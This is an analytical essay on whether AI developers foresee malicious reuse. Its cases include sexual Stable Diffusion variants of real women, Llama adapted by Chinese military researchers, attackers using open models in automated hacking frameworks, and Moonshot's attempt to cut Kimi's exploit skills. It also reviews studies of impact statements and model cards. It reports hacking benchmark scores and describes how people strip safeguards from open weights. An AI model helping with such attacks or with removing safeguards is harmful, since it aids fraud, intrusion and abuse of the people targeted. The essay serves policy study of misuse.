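Supply was concentrated, with one account uploading 975 of the variants and about half of the 2,804 uploaders sharing only one. Users had tipped these uploaders about $1,500 in total, so few of them can have been uploading for the money.

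### Different evidence, different remedies

An auditor can examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, and can find an abusive image without knowing who will use the data. Stable Diffusion's variants, however, did not exist when the model was released. The earliest one in the study dates from three months later, when the site that hosted it opened. To foresee these variants, the model's makers would have had to ask who might want pictures of real people and whether the model would make them easier to produce. Someone would then have had to watch the sites where reusers shared their work to confirm the forecast.

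Openness helps outsiders find unintended harm, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. Thiel could audit LAION-5B because it was public, and he suspects that models with secret training data have the same problem to varying degrees. But publishing a model lets strangers fine-tune it on their own computers, where the maker cannot see or stop them. A developer could reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the model on its own servers while still publishing its training data, although someone determined could try to train a new model from the data.

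LAION could correct its dataset with better fingerprints and stricter filters, but that would not stop someone from training a variant on his own pictures of the victim. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites require evidence of consent, remove variants that break their rules and ban the most active uploaders. The site with the "Celebrity" label had already blocked about 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse material, and the team found no variants there that promised realistic pictures of minors. The site's operators could evidently enforce a rule when they chose to, though people who exchange such material probably prefer more private places.

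In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues found that laws mostly dealt with sharing the images and did little to address the models that produce them. The European Union's 2026 ban on AI systems that generate intimate material without consent also applies to the systems' providers, but it may still miss many model variants. A hobbyist who shares a variant for free could argue that this isn't a commercial activity, and the developer of the original model could argue that fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification" that it isn't responsible for.

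### Where the data helped the reusers

The two harms are connected, because the training data influenced what a malicious user could do with the model. Thiel told Hendrix that the first versions of Stable Diffusion had learned from a broad section of LAION-5B, including legal sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. He thinks the model's ability to combine the two mattered more than the illegal images, though these probably had some influence. If he is right, deleting the 1,008 confirmed images before training would have spared their victims a further violation but would not have removed that ability. To remove it, the developers would have had to leave out a whole category of legal pictures.

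The bias that Birhane and colleagues found in the earlier dataset also appeared in the model's behaviour. Thiel says that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes sexualise women even when the user asks for the opposite. An illustrator who wants a picture of a female lawyer may therefore get a sexualised image, which is an unintended harm. The same bias helps someone who misuses the model to make sexual pictures of a real woman.

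Uploaders decide whose likeness to reproduce, though, so it would be wrong to blame the data for the choice of victims. Women made up 95 per cent of the people depicted by the Stable Diffusion variants and 97 per cent of those depicted by variants of the newer model. The two models might share some biases, but the demand is older than either. Birhane and colleagues had found doctored sexual pictures of female celebrities in LAION-400M, so there was evidence in the data a year before the release that people were already making by hand what Stable Diffusion would make easier. An auditor looking for unintended harm can therefore find a clue to malicious reuse by asking why someone made a picture as well as what it contains.

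Cleaning the dataset after training could not change existing copies of the model. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and said that most of the harm now lay in the models. Hawkins and colleagues reported that more than a year later, people were still downloading version 1.5 from one site over 3 million times a month. Removing sexual images before training would have made misuse less convenient, but fine-tuning can restore much of what a developer leaves out.

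### What the licence foresaw

Stable Diffusion's makers anticipated some misuse in writing. CompVis, the research group behind the model, licensed it under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes this family of licences, which let anyone use and share an artefact except for listed purposes. The preamble to CompVis' licence mentions "potential misuses", and its list bans breaking the law, harming minors, spreading falsehoods in order to harm others, and defaming or harassing people. It doesn't name deepfakes or sexual images of adults. It does ban medical advice and predictions about who will commit a crime, which are unusual restrictions for an image generator. CompVis had adapted the licence from one for BLOOM, a language model.

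CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* comes closer to what happened, because it lists "Impersonating individuals without their consent" as misuse. But its developers acknowledge in a note that they took the whole section on misuse from another image generator's card. The entry on sexual content mentions the consent of "the people who might see it" but not that of the people depicted.

The safety filter had a similar gap, as the makers had prepared for accidents more carefully than for malice. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the filter removes results that "may not be desired by the model user" and that people can readily adjust it. This protects the illustrator from unwanted images but not the colleague, because the man who wants pictures of her is the user and can adjust the filter.

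The licence and the card are good evidence that the makers foresaw impersonation as a general kind of misuse, at least well enough to adopt other developers' wording about it. They contain no estimate of how many people would do it or whom they would impersonate. The borrowed wording is stronger evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, since other developers had already thought it worth a warning. Outsiders had raised the risk too. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published four days before the date on the licence, reported concern that the model lacked a rival's filters against images of public figures.

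Nobody knows how many variants people would have made without the licence. Anyone who shares a variant must pass on the licence's restrictions, whereas the terms of face datasets often vanished from derived versions. But the licence expressly permits fine-tuning, so a person may make a variant that generates pictures of a real woman and break no rule until he uses it for a banned purpose. If he keeps the pictures to himself in a country where making them is legal, it isn't obvious which clause he has violated. CompVis also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but that right has little effect on a file on a private computer. The woman is not a party to the agreement and would probably have to rely on other law.

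Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that the model was subject to "our ethical use license". The licence may well restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it gives a hosting site a reason to remove a variant, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous uploader. Some uploaders added a warning asking people not to make or publish explicit pictures with their variants, but Hawkins and colleagues found that they described no measures to prevent it.

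## Open-weight language models reused by militaries and criminals

Meta also relied on written terms when it published its Llama language models. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them on their own computers and alter them. Meta's terms banned using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. The company had therefore foreseen military use, but researchers tied to China's military still built on Llama.

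### ChatBIT

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built by adapting an early version of Llama to gather and process intelligence and supply reliable information for operational decisions. They hoped to apply it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. Reuters revealed the work on 1 November in a report that Dawn published in full as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

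It is unclear how much Llama helped ChatBIT's developers. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. They had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words or word fragments used to train most models. But training a model from scratch takes far more data than adapting a finished one, which is a good reason to start from Llama.

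Reuters also found that researchers at a Chinese state aerospace company had used Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". Another paper it found described using Llama in "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Later evidence supports the second answer. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the two open-weight models it thought most likely to lead in hacking ability. Both models in the study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, were Chinese, so the Chinese army no longer needs Llama.

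RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the ban was also hard to enforce because people can modify a released model for purposes its maker never intended. Meta's rules did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama, and Nover mentions in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that some open-source advocates say the rules disqualify the model as open source.

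### The same use, forbidden and permitted

Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security.

| Who uses Llama to analyse military intelligence | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military researchers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| American military analysts | Forbidden | Permitted |

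If misuse means any use outside the maker's intended use, the table shows that the Chinese use was misuse throughout and that the American use stopped being misuse on the day Meta permitted it. A company may choose whom to help, and an American company has obvious reasons to prefer its own government. But this definition only distinguishes uses the maker permits from uses it doesn't.

Reuse is malicious only if the reuser aims at harm, so Duff's failure test applies to the Chinese and American militaries alike. In peacetime, a Chinese analyst might use ChatBIT to summarise reports on a rival navy. His plan would not fail if nobody got hurt, and his superiors would probably say they hoped to deter a war. In wartime, the same summaries might help to sink a ship, and the plan would fail if the ship survived. The test gives the same results for an American analyst. Someone who calls only one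 of the two analysts malicious is judging by allegiance, and a judge in Beijing could use the same definition to condemn the other.

The armies may differ in what they fight for, and planning to conquer a neighbour seems a worse purpose than planning to defend one. But judging them by purpose requires evidence about a particular plan, and the reported contents of the ChatBIT paper don't include any. The laws of war offer a standard that doesn't depend on nationality, because they forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whoever carries them out. By that standard, neither use in the table is malicious until somebody uses the software for such an attack. "Intelligence policing" might become malicious sooner if the police used it to find and jail peaceful critics, though Reuters did not report that they had.

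Meta's announcement also makes the other half of the definition, which requires that the maker had no harmful intent, harder to apply. A company that licenses a model to an army accepts that some users will try to hurt people. Accepting this is not the same as intending it, and Meta built Llama for general purposes, but "developed without harmful intent" fit Llama better when the ban applied to everyone.

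### Attackers with automated tools

Criminals who break into computers for ransom can't defend their use of open-weight models as soldiers can. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for defensive red-teaming in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. They combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers.

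These attackers often reuse a framework and a model together. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and thought the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A framework searches exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and runs cheaply on a large scale, so it can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Brundage and colleagues predicted something close to this in 2018, based on AI's efficiency and scalability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

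Known defences can stop familiar attacks, and the NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

On 3 November the agency's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet observed a matching increase in exploitation at the time. Three weeks later the agency said a "marked" rise had begun in September. The agency successfully forecast a general kind of misuse, though "marked" is imprecise and the evidence for the rise comes from the agency itself.

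### Which model did the attacker use?

The NCSC's phrase "open models or illegal API resellers" covers two different failures. With an open model, the developer has published something it can no longer control. With an illegal reseller, the company kept the model on its own servers, but someone sold access without its permission. The agency named six frameworks but no models, and a victim's evidence would rarely show which model the attacker used. The framework leaves traces in the victim's network, but the model that generated each step runs elsewhere, and different models can issue the same commands.

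A company that hosts a model, as Anthropic does with Claude, can tell when an attacker uses it. But Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cautions that Anthropic sees only its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell altered models and complete AI hacking services. Someone who buys such a service may not even know which model it uses.

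The reports are therefore good evidence that some attackers use open models. But we can't tell from them whether a given attack used Llama, Kimi or DeepSeek, or how many attacks would have happened without open models. Nobody has published figures on this, but suppose that 60 of 100 attackers used open models, and that 45 of those 60 would otherwise have bought resold access. Only 15 attackers would then have depended on open weights.

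### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, anticipated this kind of misuse and tried to reduce it before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* in October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

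Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

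| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have been. The same change can be described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which sounds more impressive. An attacker can make up much of that difference by trying again. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solves 81 per cent of them in three attempts would solve about 42 per cent in one and 89 per cent in four. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less.

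If the two sources that Moonshot identified had explained most of the ability, the score should have fallen much further. Either the removal missed a lot of material or the ability comes mostly from general programming skill, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two. The second explanation is plausible because, to exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake and work out what the program will do when it goes wrong. Repairing the flaw takes much the same skills, so a model developer can't remove them and still sell a good coding assistant.

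Biology may be different. Thinking Machines, an American company that has released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, suggests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that dangerous biological knowledge depends more on specific findings in specific documents, which a developer could leave out without affecting ordinary use. In early experiments, filtering such documents lowered models' scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. The company still treats the effectiveness of filtering as an open question, because a capable model might infer what was removed.

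Moonshot foresaw the misuse better than most developers do. It measured its model's hacking ability, tried a remedy and published a disappointing result. Maier reasonably suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. But Moonshot could not choose who would download the weights, and even the best estimate of a model's hacking ability doesn't give a developer that control.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so its open weights do not extend the frontier of hacking ability. On the company's own test, the removal also moved the model from just above DeepSeek's to just below it. AISI's independent *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 had come out in June, five months before Moonshot published K3.1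 Pro's weights, so the release met the three-month rule. But no open-weight model had previously matched Claude Mythos 5, and an attacker who wanted to avoid monitoring could now download a more capable model than before.

The 81 per cent is not the chance of a successful attack on a real company. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required it to run its own code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, which used a different test, K3 ran its own code in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Moonshot's hints may explain some of the difference between K3's two results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive work in the joint evaluation.

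Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, instead delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk from a model it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. A developer fully controls the weights during such a delay but loses all control once it publishes them.

### The argument over open weights

People have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere, and no company can alter or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but uses them in its own safety research. Thinking Machines says that outsiders learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study the weights, and that without strong open models a few laboratories would control how everyone uses AI. Moonshot argues that its model will help teams check old software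 that rarely gets a security review.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent. The maker of a closed model can ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards.

Security specialists argued about hacking tools in similar terms for decades. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts on open AI. It quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which found a general consensus that open security tools do defenders more good than harm, since attackers will often get the tools anyway. Attackers have now used such tools against a growing number of victims. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from an NCSC official that defenders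 cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The argument that "they will get it anyway" also applies better to a hacking framework than to a large model. A few programmers can write a framework, but a criminal gang is very unlikely to train a model with 3 trillion parameters. It can use one only if a company releases it or someone sells access. According to an article in Lawfare, a warning from the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance, amounts to an admission that governments can no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions. That may be right about today's open models, but it doesn't follow that the next one should be public.

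François and colleagues point out that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change, so they also consider what the user is able to do. In the past, the need for skill stopped some people from doing harm. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that murderous doctors are rare because their long training also teaches ethics, and that small, cheap open models remove this filter. Many skilled hackers were criminals before AI, so the filter was imperfect, but it plausibly kept many people out.

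Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objects that weights do nothing alone, because an attacker also needs a framework and enough computing power to run a very large model. But the frameworks are now widely available, and AISI's figures suggest that the computing power is affordable. At advertised prices, one run through a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but didn't get as far.

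Developers usually respond to these worries by assessing how much risk their own model adds to that of existing open models. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test the Inkling models, tested versions without safeguards itself, and concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI made it as dangerous as it could to estimate the worst case. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* reports that the model might slightly raise the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

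Comparing a new model with those already public is right for a single decision, because an attacker gains little from a second model that is no better than the first. But small increases in danger add up across makers, as they did across GPT-2's staged releases. If every maker released a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the best one already public, ten releases would raise the level of danger by 63 per cent. Moonshot's rule has a related weakness, because it fixes how far open models trail closed ones but doesn't limit how dangerous open models become.

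In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. How much this delay helps depends on whether defenders use it to fix their systems. A large company might manage that in five months, but a small hospital with old equipment might not.

Releasing the weights of more dangerous models could do far more harm, but also far more good. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, though this is a personal estimate and could be wrong by a large factor. The piece nevertheless expresses more concern about extremely powerful AI escaping human control, and suggests that open weights could reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and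 making the public more aware of AI. Its argument includes the people whom openness might save, whom a developer would leave out by listing only misuses.

Several proposals would widen access gradually. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. Thinking Machines would give defenders a model first, then let the public use it under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. During the monitored stage, the developer could see real misuse while there was still time to respond. But the developer would probably see too little of it, because attackers who expect the weights to be published have a good reason to wait for them.

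## Model cards and impact statements: what researchers foresaw

Moonshot and Thinking Machines chose to write about misuse when they released their models. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, required every paper to include a "broader impact" section on its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues report in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) that the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". That wording separated malicious reuse from accidents. The requirement lasted a year and produced 1,898 statements. Only 4 per cent of the papers belonged to the conference's category for social aspects of machine learning, so most of the authors had other interests.

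### What 1,898 impact statements mentioned

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 impact statements and sorted the contents into themes. They noted which areas of life the authors expected to affect, whether for good or harm, how specific and certain the authors were, and what remedies they proposed. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24 per cent of the sample raised bias, 21 per cent robustness and reliability, 19 per cent privacy, 10 per cent the environment and 6 per cent labour. Harm in all these areas can occur without anyone intending it. Some authors left out negative effects or stated that there were none.

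Ashurst and colleagues counted words in all 1,898 statements. "Privacy" occurred 403 times, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. At most 6 per cent of the statements therefore contained "malicious", and the real share was probably lower because a few authors wrote at length about misuse. But the count misses anyone who wrote "abuse" or "bad actors" instead. Although the count is a rough guide, it suggests that most authors did not discuss people who might deliberately use their work to do harm.

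Many researchers had little reason to discuss misuse. A proof about how fast an algorithm converges gives a fraudster nothing obvious to use, and a quarter of the theory papers opted out of writing a statement, against 2 per cent of the applied ones. Most statements were also short, averaging 169 words, or about seven sentences. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs. The official guidance was thin, and some authors considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months. The Duke team recorded its footage in 2014, so a six-month limit would have excluded later events in Xinjiang.

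The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this kind of analysis. Few teams can dedicate people to it. However, the MegaSyn scientists thought of a misuse soon after a security conference asked them to look for one, so asking researchers directly about misuse may matter more than how much time they have to consider it.

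### "Malicious or unintended uses"

In 2021 NeurIPS made its question less direct by replacing the separate statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, the conference's programme chairs, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that they made the change because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society. The examples included "potential malicious or unintended uses like disinformation or surveillance".

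Like ACL Rolling Review's guidance, this phrase groups malicious uses with unintended ones. Unintended uses can be harmless, as when a daughter uses the voice model to record a keepsake of her father's voice. An author who has thought about only one of the two kinds can still tick "yes". The voice group could do so after writing a paragraph on garbled drug doses, without having thought of the call to the grandmother. *KaliBench* (2026), a paper on AI and hacking tools, reproduces a version of the checklist that still has the same phrase.

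The checklist also gave authors less reason to write at length about harms. That discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statements had not. NeurIPS added a page to make room, but authors could fill it with results instead. And since the discussion no longer needs its own heading, it is hard to repeat the 2020 count to see whether authors have become better at anticipating misuse.

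Language researchers have kept separate ethics statements. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,580 of them from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Misuse was among the most frequent concerns, along with bias and privacy, but more than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Most statements were disclaimers, for instance that the researchers had followed the field's code of ethics or paid their annotators fairly. The team also asked 200 people, some of them professionals in the field, what worried them. Impersonation came up more often in their answers than in the ethics statements. It is one of the most common ways to abuse a model that writes or speaks like a person, and people can think of it without technical training.

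Writing down a harm may not lead anyone to prevent it. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, lets reviewers flag ethical concerns about a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in public again. In 217 of them the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, in 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it, and in only 76, or 17 per cent, had they changed their methods or procedures, such as who could get the data. The flags covered privacy and fairness as well as harmful applications, and the study could not count authors who gave up a project because of a flag. But reviewers see a paper when the work is nearly done, and one of the three authors interviewed had rewritten the introduction and abstract and left the methods almost untouched.

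### Half a million model cards

Model cards are written closer to a model's release than conference papers are. In July 2024, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
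|---|---|---|
| All cards on the site | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 14% |
| With real content in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With content that was not a copy of another card's | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85 per cent of the 64,116 risk sections had no substance. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left Hugging Face's template unchanged, including its request to fill in the risks. Most of the others without substance only referred readers to another card. In an earlier snapshot, from October 2022, 17 per cent of cards had risk sections. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because many newer models are fine-tuned versions of older ones, whose makers reuse the original text. Stable Diffusion's makers had similarly borrowed their section on misuse.

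The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the risks named in the remaining cards. They gave it definitions and examples and had it rewrite each risk as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". They adjusted the instructions until the results matched those of human readers, with 90 per cent agreement on a sample of 50 cards. This produced 37,401 mentions of risks, which they reduced to a catalogue of 2,863 different risks by removing duplicates, first with software and then by hand.

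The format suits unintended harm better than misuse. Each phrase presents the model as the source of the harm, which is natural for a program that misunderstands an accent but awkward for one that a swindler uses. One entry in the catalogue, for a model that makes videos, reads "outputs realistic faces", which leaves unclear whether the developer was thinking of fraud.

GPT-4o then sorted the risks into the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, one of which is "malicious actors and misuse". It classified each risk three times, and the team kept an answer only if it came up at least twice. On 50 risks that people had also classified, GPT-4o agreed with them 84 per cent of the time. Rao and colleagues used the same procedure to classify 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. For risks that researchers had anticipated, they used the 967 entries then in the repository and kept the labels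 its human coders had assigned.

| Domain | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | Over 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Malicious use made up 17 per cent of the risks researchers identified. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of all incidents, the largest share of any type of malicious use. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts tend to overlook harms of this kind, developers more so than researchers.

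### Did they really have a blind spot?

The news reports behind the incident database probably favour crimes, but this bias would have to be strong to explain the gap. Of every 100 recorded incidents, about 22 were malicious and 78 were not. If journalists were twice as likely to report a malicious case as any other, we should halve the 22, which leaves 11 out of 89, or 12 per cent. To bring the share down to the developers' 4 per cent, journalists would have to be about seven times as likely to report malicious cases. That seems a lot, especially as many victims of fraud never tell anyone or don't know that AI was involved.

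The gap between the researchers' 17 per cent and the incidents' 22 per cent is much easier to explain. Journalists would only have to be 1.4 times as likely to report a malicious case as any other to produce it. Labelling could also explain part of the gap, since people classified the researchers' risks and GPT-4o classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository's risks, it agreed with the human coders 83 per cent of the time, and its most common wrong label was malicious use, which it gave in 32 cases. If the trial covered all 967 risks, using GPT-4o's labels would have raised the researchers' share by about 3 percentage points, before subtracting any malicious risks that it missed.

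One of the 32 concerned a system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators". The human coders had placed it under system failures. Rao and colleagues defend GPT-4o's choice, because many risks fit more than one domain. But people can use a system in ways its creators didn't intend without meaning harm, so the choice looks like the same confusion as in the NeurIPS checklist. The team checked the developers' catalogue by hand and found less than 1 per cent of it misclassified, so the error probably has very little effect on the 4 per cent figure.

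The models that developers documented may also differ from those that criminals used. Language models account for 62 per cent of those on Hugging Face, whereas many fraud cases involve synthetic video, like the deepfakes that cheated Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Someone who publishes a program for sorting customer reviews has no reason to warn about deepfakes. The catalogue allows a rough check of this. Models that take several kinds of input, such as text together with images, accounted for about 2 per cent of all its risks but 14 per cent of those about malicious use. About 16 of the 57 risks listed for these models therefore concerned malicious use. That is more than a quarter, at least as high as the share among incidents. The numbers are too small for the exact fraction to be reliable, but developers of such models seem to consider malicious use far more often than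 the overall figure suggests.

The percentages are also hard to compare because the cards' percentages are shares of what developers wrote, while the incidents' percentages are shares of what happened. If every card named malicious use once, along with 24 other limitations, malicious use would make up 4 per cent of the mentions even though every developer had foreseen it. Adding more lines about bias would lower that share without meaning that developers had overlooked malicious use.

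The share of cards that mention malicious use at all is more informative. Four per cent of 37,401 mentions is about 1,500. Even if each were in a different card, they would cover at most about one in six of the 9,668 cards with real content, and roughly one in 300 of all the cards on the site. So at least five out of six developers who described risks, or copied someone else's description, left out malicious use. This result doesn't depend on what journalists report or on how many other risks a developer lists.

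The finding about developers therefore holds only as a finding about what they publish. As with companies' filings, an omission doesn't prove that nobody foresaw the risk. A developer may think the risk too obvious to mention, or may leave it to the licence. Some may keep quiet on purpose, as the MegaSyn team did about its methods, to avoid helping anyone misuse them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could exploit a list of models' weaknesses, though they think their catalogue adds little to the danger because it draws on public text. The claim that researchers have a blind spot is much weaker, since a modest bias in the news would be enough to produce the difference.

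The share of malicious use in the catalogue rose fourfold between the 2022 and 2024 snapshots. Some of that increase must be hindsight, because newspapers had already reported deepfake fraud by 2024. Measuring foresight would require comparing each incident in which the model is known with the model's card as it stood beforehand. Allmendinger and colleagues made this kind of comparison with companies' filings, and their results depended heavily on the level of detail. The share of incidents whose risk did not appear in the filings fell from half to 42 per cent when the team used seven broad domains instead of 24 types of risk, and to 26 per cent when any mention of harm from AI was enough. A card warning that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly" might pass the loosest of these tests, but it would not help anybody prepare.

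### Tools that help people imagine harm

Several groups have built software that helps developers fill in such documents by suggesting uses, suggesting harms or looking up past incidents. One of the first was *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), which Buçinca, Pham and colleagues presented in 2023. A developer describes how a system will be deployed, and the tool combines common ways AI goes wrong with the people who might be affected, then generates an example of harm for each combination. The team tried it on five scenarios and interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who found harms they believed they would otherwise have missed.

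AHA! starts from the system's own bad behaviour. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on a newer tool, describes AHA! as a way to reflect on how system failures affect different people. This is a sensible way to look for unintended harm, and for the voice model it might well help researchers foresee the patient who takes the garbled dose. It is less likely to help them foresee the fraudster, because the model works perfectly when he clones a stranger's voice.

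*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. As they write, Farsight searches for news reports of incidents that resemble their instructions. It also draws a branching diagram that leads from the application to its possible uses, then to the people each use affects, and then to possible harms. Users can edit any part of the diagram, because the designers thought people would learn more by taking part than by reading a list. In a study with 42 such builders, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool.

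Malicious reuse fits naturally into the diagram at the step from application to uses, where someone can add a criminal use before asking who would suffer from it. The search for incidents may be less helpful because it works by similarity, so a maker who describes the intended purpose will tend to find cases in which that purpose went wrong. For example, instructions for reading aloud whatever a patient types have little in common with a report of a scam about a grandson who needs bail money.

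*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve the model card itself. It points out that AHA! and Farsight look at how people will use a system but cannot distinguish one underlying model from another. An image generator trained on pornography, for example, should carry a warning that a safer one may not need. RiskRAG retrieves relevant passages from the 2,672 original risk sections and from 649 incidents, and a language model turns them into a draft report organized by use, with suggested remedies. Malicious use is much more common among the incidents than in the cards, so including them should make up for some of what the cards leave out.

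Sixteen developers helped design the RiskRAG report. The team then asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model for use in hiring, a high-risk use, and 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. In a larger study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for work in the media industry. Those who had the RiskRAG report decided more cautiously and gave better reasons for their choice.

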